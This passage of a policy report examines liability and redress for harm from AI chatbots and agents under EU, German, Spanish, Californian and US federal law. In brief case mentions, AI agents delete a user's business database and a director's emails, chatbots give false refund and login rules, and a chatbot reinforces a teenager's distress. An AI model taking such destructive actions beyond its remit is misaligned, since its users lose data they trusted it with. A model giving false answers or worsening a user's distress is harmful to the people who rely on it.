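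A chatbot company could say the same about the bookcase. The best reply is that the newspaper's words were already in it when the reader bought it, whereas a chatbot generates its words by running, and the directive recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". This reply is convincing when an agent deletes files, and fairly convincing when a chatbot reinforces a teenager's distress over several months. It is weaker for a single false sentence, which harms the reader in the same way whether a journalist or a model wrote it. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide this, and until then nobody can be sure how many chatbot injuries the directive covers.

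### How a claimant can prove a defect

The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Suppose a family sues over a relative's death. The directive makes proof easier in stages:

1. The family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, such as the stored conversation.
2. The court then requires the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as safety tests, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and order the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
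3. If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the company does disclose it but proof is still excessively difficult, for example because of the complexity of machine learning, the family has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

A court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect.

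These rules would have greatly helped a claimant like Liang, who could not see how the Hangzhou company worked internally, if he had suffered an injury. They help less with the statistical problem in the suicide cases, because a family that can show only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused the death has not shown that it likely did. The reduced standard helps most in countries such as Germany, where judges normally must be almost certain of a fact to accept it.

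A company has a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence is unlikely to work for hallucinations, which researchers have documented for years. The company also cannot avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was software still under its control, including its own updates.

No contract can limit these claims, so Anthropic's European liability cap would not apply to them. But a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for example by failing to install a safety update. Companies will probably argue that a user who did not check an answer was also at fault, and the old dispute about who has to check would then become a dispute about how much to reduce the compensation.

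### Which of the earlier harms it covers

Only individuals can claim, and only for three kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless it was used exclusively for work; and loss of data that the owner did not use for work. The earlier cases happened too soon for the directive to apply, and most happened outside the EU. The table shows the probable result if a new product caused the same harm in Europe.

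| Earlier case | Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt and Air Canada | Overpaid fares | No | Pure economic loss |
| Liang and the Hangzhou company | A false promise, no proven loss | No | None of the three kinds of damage |
| The Munich publishers and Google | Damaged reputation | No | The claimants are companies, and reputation is not on the list |
| Elmfelt and OpenAI | Eviction from a rented flat | Mostly not | Pure economic loss, though a medically recognised illness could count |
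| The Raine family and OpenAI | A death | Yes, in principle | The family must still establish a defect and causation, and overcome the exclusion of information |
| Lemkin and Replit | A deleted business database | No | Professional data, which he also recovered |
| The Meta director and OpenClaw | Deleted emails | Perhaps | Only if the emails were private and the software was supplied commercially |

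The exclusion for professional data is stricter than the one for property. A freelance photographer who uses a laptop for both work and holidays can claim for it if an agent ruins it, but can't claim for a file used for both if the agent erases it. The directive's stated reason is to avoid too many lawsuits.

The directive does not cover pure economic loss, so users who lose the same amount may not have the same right to claim. Suppose three users each lose €5,000. One follows a chatbot's dangerous advice, is injured and misses €5,000 in wages. Another pays a recovery firm €5,000 to restore family photographs that an agent deleted. The third misses a cancellation date because of a false answer and forfeits a €5,000 deposit. The first two can claim if they prove a defect, since the directive covers every material loss that follows from an injury or from lost private data. The third cannot,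 because the lost deposit did not result from an injury or from damage to property or data.

Lawyers traditionally defend this distinction by pointing out that financial losses have no natural limit. A falling bookcase can hurt only the people beneath it, whereas one false statement about a tax deadline could cost a million readers money. The argument is reasonable for a general-purpose chatbot but much weaker for an airline's answer about its own fares, because the airline knows who bought tickets and has received the extra money. Misled customers have to rely on contract, misrepresentation or consumer law, which the directive leaves in place.

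### How far member states have put it into law

A directive does not apply directly between private parties, so each of the 27 member states has to pass its own version. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, listed three countries as finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no publicly known progress. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), in an update for August 2026, listed the same three as finished.

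Germany has since joined them. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), its parliament passed the new law on 8 October, the first full revision of German product liability law since 1989. Austria is late. Januschewsky reports that consultation on the justice ministry's draft ended on 12 November, and that the government had not put a bill to parliament by 4 December.

Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot rely on the directive in a lawsuit against a company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. The victim may also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, but that requires a second, more difficult case.

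Member states are supposed to adopt the same rules, with a few permitted exceptions. Reed Smith notes that Finland will still deny companies the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have also drafted a lower threshold for the presumption in complex cases, which the directive does not clearly allow.

### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and presume carelessness if the defendant refused. Courts could also have presumed that a company's breach of a duty of care had influenced the AI's output, if the claimant proved the breach and showed that it had probably had that effect. For systems that were not high-risk, which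 would include most customer-service chatbots, this second presumption would have applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, who was responsible for the bill in the European Parliament, opposed the decision. The proposal would have covered harms that the product liability directive leaves out, including discrimination. Both companies and individuals could have used it.

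The EU's withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive would probably have done little for customers who believed a false answer. It would have made existing claims under national law easier to prove, but it would not have created a new right to compensation for financial loss. According to its preamble, there was also no need to cover cases in which the AI only gave information or advice and a person then acted on it, because the causal chain in such cases is no harder to trace than usual. Read literally, that describes Moffatt, Elmfelt and the customer who lost a deposit. The withdrawal is a greater loss to people an AI system rejects for a job or a loan than to people a chatbot misinforms.

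### What California's AB 316 forbids

Californian law now bars defendants from arguing, as the Hamm clinic did in Germany, that nobody at the company had decided what the chatbot would say. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in October 2025. The section it added to the state's Civil Code prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". This applies to every company involved, from the model provider to the shop that uses the chatbot. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, labour unions supported the bill, and the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

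The section creates no new claim and does not shift the burden of proof. As FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows, a defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of "any other person or entity". The legislature clarified these points in amendments of September 2025. OpenAI could still make its arguments about causation and misuse in the Raine case.

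The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It may be narrower than it looks, because a company that cannot argue "the AI did it" can still argue that it could not have foreseen what the AI would do. Both arguments rest on the model's unpredictability, so a court that accepted the foreseeability argument too readily would in effect allow the prohibited defence. The court could avoid this by asking, as the Hamm court did, whether the company should have foreseen that kind of failure.

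AB 316 has a clearer effect on how a jury divides the blame. In a Californian negligence case, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a jury awarded $1 million in such damages and could assign 30% of the fault to the chatbot, the companies would owe $700,000 and nobody would pay the rest. AB 316 should prevent this, since a chatbot is presumably neither a person nor an entity. It does not help the claimant if one of the companies is bankrupt. If the jury assigned 60% of the fault to an insolvent vendor and 40% to the shop, the claimant would collect $400,000 of that award. Under the EU directive, a liable shop would owe the full amount.

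The coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco could be an early test of the section, though the rulings reported in the press have mostly concerned how to organise the cases. Judges would also have to decide whether the section applies to deaths before 2026, because California's Civil Code is not retroactive unless it says so.

### The argument over strict liability

Supporters of strict liability argue that companies will make safer products if they have to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a health chatbot injures ten users a year, at a cost of €100,000 each, and €300,000 of extra testing would prevent five injuries, or €500,000 of harm. Under strict liability, if all ten users claim, the provider would save more by testing than the tests cost, so it would pay for them. If users have to prove carelessness and only two can, the provider pays €200,000 a year. The provider would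 then save less than the tests cost, even if testing ended its liability completely.

The example also shows that much of strict liability's advantage comes from easier proof. If users had good enough access to evidence that eight of the ten could prove carelessness, a fault rule would also give the provider enough reason to test. The directive's disclosure rules may therefore matter as much as strict liability.

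Opponents argue that strict liability could make useful services unprofitable. Suppose the same chatbot leads fifty people a year to seek treatment they would otherwise have missed, a benefit worth €5 million, but the provider earns only €600,000 because most users pay nothing. Under strict liability, it would owe €500,000 for the remaining injuries and €300,000 for the tests. It would lose money because it pays for the injuries but receives little of the benefit, and it might shut down the service. It could instead make the chatbot refuse all health questions, which would protect the company but leave some users worse off.

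German industry has raised more practical objections. Lobbyregister (2026), the German parliament's lobbying register, records the industry federation BDI's view that the reform shifts a balanced system against manufacturers, creates legal uncertainty and encourages abusive lawsuits. The federation wants courts to interpret the new rules narrowly and to protect trade secrets better. In *Product liability extended*, DIHK, which represents the German chambers of commerce, also expects people to become more willing to sue. Requiring a plausible claim should stop the weakest cases, but disclosure is expensive even for a company that did nothing wrong, and some will settle to avoid it.

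Small developers may feel the change most. Januschewsky, a self-employed Austrian about to release an email app, argues that the new liability matters more to small software businesses than the EU's AI Act does. When a larger company builds a small company's software into its product, the directive lets the two agree that the larger one will not seek reimbursement from the smaller one for compensation it has paid, but the injured person can still sue the small company.

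The directive seems unlikely to cause a flood of claims over wrong answers, because it excludes the financial losses that such answers most often cause. Strict liability is easiest to justify when a company profits from the use and users cannot see the danger, as with a companion app for teenagers, and hardest to justify for free general advice that many people would otherwise go without. The Commission must report on the directive's costs, benefits and effect on insurance by December 2030, which will provide the first good evidence of how large the burden is.

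### Federal bills in the United States

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products, settling nationwide the question Judge Conway faced in *Garcia*. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI LEAD Act*, lists four grounds on which a developer could be liable: careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise, and selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Only the last resembles the European rule. The bill would also restrict unconscionable waivers of liability in contracts.

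A proposed federal bill would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue within four years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. It would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. That would help bereaved families whom the European approach would leave under the old rules, but the firm warns that judging companies by a law that did not exist when they acted may be unfair.

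In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI*, a statement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Durbin argues that the threat of lawsuits will force companies to design for safety. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, counters that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee in September 2025. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

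Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed nearly the opposite in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI to serve clients, provided the developers publish certain technical information. The professionals would have to catch the errors and be responsible for any they missed.

Other proposals would override state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI, as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a draft federal law to replace them, with an exception for child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order left AB 316 in force. The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only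 where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

The House's ban would have exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology, so people could still have sued for ordinary negligence. AB 316 applies only to AI, so the ban might have blocked it. Even without AB 316, a Californian judge would have had good reason to reject the defence that the AI was to blame, because American law does not recognise software as a person who can be held liable.

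## Duties to repair: human contact, records and complaint routes

A company can often correct a chatbot's error for a few euros on the day it happens, but a lawsuit over it a year later may cost thousands. Several laws and proposals therefore aim to get failures fixed early by giving customers access to a human, making companies keep records, or opening a route for complaints. Researchers have also built software that looks for failing conversations while they are in progress.

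### A human within three minutes

Spain has one of the most detailed laws on reaching a person. *Ley 10/2025*, published in the country's official gazette (BOE, 2025), forbids companies from using automated systems as their only customer service. Customers can ask for a human at any point in a chatbot conversation, and the company must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average. Customers who are unhappy with that person can ask for a supervisor, who must take over in the same conversation or contact them later that working day.

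The law applies to energy, water, transport, postal, telecoms and financial companies of any size, although sector rules take precedence in telecoms and finance. It applies to other businesses only if they have at least 250 employees, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. An airline would have to comply, but the small furniture shop would not. According to the law firm Monlex (2026), companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, so nobody can yet say how well the law works.

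The law's rules on complaints may matter more than its three-minute rule, because reaching a human is useful only if the company then has to act. The company must resolve a complaint within 15 working days, or respond within five days if it concerns a bill. It must address every point the customer raised, give reasons for a refusal, and name an outside body that can hear the dispute. It cannot suspend a continuing service, such as electricity, over a bill the customer is contesting. If the customer says the company broke these rules, the company must prove that it did not. An outside auditor checks its service figures, normally every year.

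The Spanish law leaves a gap before purchase, when many chatbot errors happen. It defines a customer as someone who has bought something, signed a contract or received a personalised offer. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares before booking, so a traveller in Spain in the same position might have no right to speak to a human until after paying, though the law would cover a later refund request.

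Companies object mainly to the cost of providing human contact. If a chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day, one customer in ten asks for a human, and each call takes six minutes, the company needs 100 hours of staff time a day. At €20 an hour, that costs €2,000 a day, and the company needs extra staff to keep waits short at busy times. Customers, including those who were happy with the chatbot, will pay some of this cost through higher prices.

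Humans also make mistakes. According to the preamble to the Spanish law, call centre staff without specific training give customers differing and even contradictory information. A right to ask for a human also does not help a customer who has no reason to doubt the chatbot. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee on the day of booking, but the error went uncorrected.

### Human contact in EU and American proposals

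The EU has a narrower right that does apply before a purchase. Hosford and Burne (2026), in *You now have a new legal right to speak to a human*, report that Irish consumers have been able to refuse to deal with a chatbot when buying financial products since 3 July 2026. Wilson, in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, attributes the change to new EU rules. The rules come from a 2023 directive on financial contracts made at a distance. The directive also lets customers ask for a human after signing, but only in justified cases.

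Outside finance, consumers have no general right to human contact. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* reports that the European Commission found this gap in its review of consumer law. The Commission's summary of its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, lists subjects including manipulative design, influencer marketing, addictive features and unfair pricing. It does not list a right to human contact, though it also refers to unspecified "horizontal measures".

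Article 10 of the proposal might also help indirectly. It would prohibit any trader from designing an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A company that hid the option to reach a human behind layers of chatbot menus might break that rule. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements that are widespread across the EU. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only a year after they enter into force.

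The Commission estimates that the package could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, cites that figure but argues that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. In EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three retail trade associations ask lawmakers to focus on enforcement and avoid unnecessary new burdens on companies that already comply.

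The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examined bank chatbots in June 2023. It estimated that about 37% of the US population had used one in 2022. Customers had complained of "doom loops", in which the chatbot repeated unhelpful answers and offered no way to reach a person. The bureau warned that a bank could break the law if its chatbot failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a charge. In August 2024 it announced plans for rules against chatbots that waste customers' time, but no rules followed. In February 2025 the new administration ordered the bureau's staff to stop most of their work.

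The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a Senate bill from July 2025, would require companies to tell customers at the start of a call that they are talking to an AI, and to transfer them to a human on request. The human would have to be in the United States, because the bill is also meant to protect American jobs. That requirement would raise costs without improving the repair, since an employee in Manila can refund a fare as easily as one in Ohio.

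### Software that looks for breakdowns

Customers who don't notice an error will not ask for a human, so some researchers want software to detect it for them. Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, describe a system that checks every reply before the user sees it:

1. A mid-sized language model drafts a reply.
2. A much smaller model, the monitor, receives the conversation and the draft. It classifies the draft as a breakdown or not, gives a confidence between 0 and 1, and can add a short explanation.
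3. If the monitor finds no breakdown, or its confidence is below a set threshold, the user gets the draft.
4. Otherwise a much larger model writes a new reply, and the monitor checks that too. This can repeat a fixed number of times.

The system thus escalates to a larger model and never to a person, though a company could put a human at the fourth step.

The researchers trained the monitor on conversations in which 15 to 30 people had judged each chatbot reply, and on explanations of those judgements written by a larger model. The monitor was right 81.5% of the time on new English conversations from the same collection and 67.9% of the time on Japanese ones. Some larger models did better, reaching 85.5% in English and 89% in Japanese on smaller samples, but they cost more to run.

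The researchers also tested the monitor on records of service calls, a kind of data it had not been trained on. A call counted as a failure if the customer hung up late in the call or had to be forwarded. The monitor's accuracy was 67.2%. Only about a third of the calls failed, so a program that predicted success every time would have scored about the same. The monitor was more useful than such a program because it did find failures. If a third of the test calls failed, its published scores imply that it caught about three-quarters of the failures, but also that about half of its alarms were false. A company that sent every flagged call to a human would be sending nearly half of all its calls.

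The estimated cost of a conversation with 15 replies, at prices from May 2025, was as follows:

| Setup | Cost |
|---|---|
| Largest model for every reply | $0.0461 |
| Mid-sized model for every reply | $0.0138 |
| Mid-sized model, monitor, and largest model for one reply in ten | $0.0213 |

Ghassel and colleagues emphasise that the monitored system costs 54% less than using the largest model throughout. But it costs about 54% more than using the mid-sized model alone, which is the better comparison for a company that would never have paid for the largest. The estimate also omits the cost of drafts the system discards. All these options still cost far less than human help. Five minutes of an employee's time at $20 an hour costs $1.67, nearly eighty times as much as the whole monitored conversation.

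The monitor's greatest weakness is that the people who labelled its data judged whether replies were coherent and relevant, not whether they were correct. In one example, a chatbot says that it is nice to go shopping alone and later that it is fun to go with somebody. Air Canada's reply about refunds was coherent and relevant but wrong, and a monitor with access only to the conversation could not have detected the error. It would also need the airline's policy, and a company that can compare each reply with its policy could prevent many of the errors in the first place.

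### How users respond to a handover

Experiments on chatbot breakdowns are easier to find than experiments on what happens when a human takes over. In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) had 257 people carry out three tasks with a prototype banking and insurance chatbot. The chatbot failed on the first, second or third task, or on none. A failure reduced trust, and a recent one reduced it more. When the chatbot completed the next task, users' trust in it for that task recovered. How important the tasks were did not affect trust afterwards.

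A prompt and successful handover might restore trust in a similar way, but the experiment did not test one. Restored trust is also not always good for the customer, who may check less carefully next time.

In a 2019 experiment by Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 203 people compared eight ways a chatbot could handle a misunderstanding, including passing the user to a human. People generally preferred a chatbot that offered a choice of possible meanings or explained what it had failed to understand. Those responses suit a misunderstood question, which the user can clear up in seconds, but the finding is weaker evidence about a disputed refund, where the chatbot may understand the request but have no authority to pay.

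Zhang, Liang and Wu interviewed 23 people about bad experiences with chatbots for *When chatbots fail* (2024). Poor coordination with human staff was a common complaint. They also cite research by Le and colleagues in which customers were more satisfied when they could see the chatbot and the employee working together. A handover that makes the customer start again loses that advantage. Passing the transcript to the employee would prevent this and give the company a record of the error.

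### Why one screenshot can decide a claim

A chatbot's misleading reply can be harder to prove than an error in a printed price list, because the reply may exist only once. The model chooses among likely words with some randomness, so the same question can produce a different answer a minute later. A change to the model, its instructions or the company's documents can make the original answer impossible to reproduce. If the customer has no copy and the company has deleted the conversation, the customer has only their memory to set against the company's assurance that its chatbot would never say such a thing.

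Before the case began, Moffatt's screenshot had settled what the chatbot told him. But anyone with basic computer skills can fake a screenshot, and even a real one can leave out an earlier message in which the user pushed the chatbot towards the answer. A complete transcript held by the company protects both sides, but finding the cause of the error requires other records.

| Record | Who usually has it | What it can prove | How a customer can get it |
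|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The deployer or its vendor | What the chatbot told the customer, and in answer to what | A screenshot, a download from the account, or a data access request |
| The model version and date | The vendor and the model provider | Whether an update introduced the error | Usually only through a court |
| The system prompt | The vendor and perhaps the deployer | Whether someone told the chatbot to give definite answers | Usually only through a court |
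| The documents supplied to the model | The vendor and the deployer | Whether an old policy page caused the error | Through a court, or from a public web archive if the page was online |
| The log of an agent's actions | Whoever runs the agent | Which command deleted the file or placed the order | The account history, if the service shows it, or a court |

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation normally requires a company to give people a copy of their personal data within a month of a request, free of charge. Personal data includes chats linked to a customer account but generally not the system prompt or the model version, so customers can find out what the chatbot told them but not why. Someone who used the chatbot without logging in may have trouble showing which conversation was theirs.

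Under the Spanish law, a customer who complains can also ask for written confirmation of the complaint's content, date and time. If the customer complains by phone, video call or instant message and expressly consents, the company must record the complaint and keep the recording or a transcript until it has notified the customer of the outcome. These rules document the complaint better than the error that led to it. The company need not give written confirmation of a question that the chatbot answers on the spot, before any purchase. It may also delete the recording once it has notified the customer that it rejected the complaint, even though the customer might then want to go to court.

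The serious objection to storing conversations is privacy, since storage is cheap. A conversation like the one in Ghassel and colleagues' cost estimate takes up about five kilobytes of text, so a million would fit on an ordinary memory stick. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and a thief could steal any stored conversation or a bankrupt company could try to sell it. Data protection law also requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

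A company can largely reconcile keeping records for complaints with protecting customers' privacy. Its chatbot could offer to email the customer a transcript at the end of each conversation, with the date, the model version and a reference number. The company could then delete its own copy once the time for complaints or claims has passed. The system prompt and the versions of each policy page usually contain no customer data, so privacy is no reason to discard them.

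### Where a complaint can go

If a company doesn't resolve a complaint, the customer may be able to take it to an ombudsman, an independent body that decides disputes without a court. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is free for consumers, and its decisions bind the firm if the customer accepts them. After a few free cases, each further one cost the firm £650 in 2025, whoever won. A bank that has used up its free cases therefore spends far more contesting a £40 complaint than refunding the customer. The fee reverses the incentive that the Swiss phone company GoMo had to refuse a small refund, but it can also push firms to pay complaints that have no merit.

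Most ombudsmen cover one industry, such as banking or energy. People who get a false answer from a general-purpose chatbot usually have no comparable body to complain to. They can write to the provider, but may be sent to a web form, as the Munich publishers were.

Regulators generally look for patterns of misconduct rather than recover individual losses. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone can complain to the national authority about a breach of the Act, but giving a user the wrong fare or refund rule is not in itself a breach. The Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems, which do not include most customer-service chatbots. Public incident databases have no power over companies. They are useful to researchers such as Wang and colleagues, but they omit incidents that nobody reports.

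Most small losses never reach an ombudsman. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their interviewees coped with a chatbot's failure by accepting it or withdrawing, and most failures in WildChat also went unreported. Suppose a chatbot understates a fee by €5 to 10,000 customers, who lose €50,000 between them. If one in a hundred complains to the company, and one in twenty of those goes on to an ombudsman, the ombudsman sees five disputes worth €25 in total, with nothing to suggest a serious problem.

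The company could correct this more easily than any outside body. One confirmed error would justify searching the stored conversations for the same answer and writing to everyone who received it, as a car manufacturer recalls every car with a faulty part. The Spanish complaint rules do not require such a search. A search would also have helped the other Cursor customers who got the same false login rule.

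Companies can also report figures that do not depend on complaints. From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The count will not show how many users needed a referral and did not get one, but the state can question operators about it.

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty falls on the company that develops the chatbot, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. This could be the vendor or the shop. Companies that breach the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act requires little else for an ordinary customer-service chatbot, and the law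 firm Goodwin (2025) describes the obligations on such tools as minimal.

The disclosure rule works well in a case like Cursor's, because a customer who knows that software wrote the email has a reason to ask a human before cancelling. Disclosure also matters to someone who is becoming attached to a chatbot. California requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not a person.

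In most of the other cases, however, the user already knew they were dealing with an AI. Liang, Elmfelt and the journalist in *Walters* had all chosen to use a chatbot. Customers cannot learn from an AI notice which answer is wrong, whether the company will honour it, or how to reach someone who can put it right. The notice may also weaken a customer's later claim, as a disclaimer may. Lawmakers could prevent this by providing that the notice does not reduce the company's responsibility for its chatbot's answers.

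### The case for narrower chatbots

Companies could prevent some of these failures by using chatbots that do less. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue that general chatbots project confidence but often fail to meet people's needs in complex or high-stakes situations. They recommend a variety of task-specific tools, along with institutional safeguards.

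Customer service used chatbots long before ChatGPT. Følstad and colleagues describe chatbots that match each question to one of a fixed set of intents, such as "cancel my card", and return a reply that the company wrote and checked in advance. A large chatbot of this kind may distinguish several thousand intents. These chatbots can pick the wrong intent or fail to recognise a question, but they cannot invent a refund rule. A chatbot based on a language model can handle many more questions but may hallucinate or contradict the company's policy.

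Someone can read a few thousand prepared answers before a chatbot launches, and correcting one corrects it for every customer. Prepared answers can still be wrong, and Air Canada's chatbot may well have been an older system that used them.

Whether a narrow or a general chatbot is better depends on how much harm an error does. Out of 1,000 questions, a narrow chatbot might answer 700 correctly and 20 wrongly, and pass 280 to staff at €5 each. A general one might answer 950 correctly and 50 wrongly, and pass on none. The narrow chatbot costs €1,400 more in staff time and avoids 30 errors, so it is the better choice if the average error does more than about €47 of harm. A general chatbot is therefore good enough for questions about opening hours but a poor choice for air fares. But the company pays for the staff, while customers bear most of the harm unless they claim compensation. A company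 that considers only its own costs will therefore choose the general chatbot too often.

A company can also combine the two designs. A language model can work out what the customer is asking, and the software can then return the approved text whenever the question concerns prices, refunds or legal rights. Customers keep most of the convenience, and the answers most likely to cost them money come from a document that somebody has checked. This is harder for a provider such as OpenAI, whose users may ask about the tenancy law of any country, because nobody can write and check all those answers in advance.
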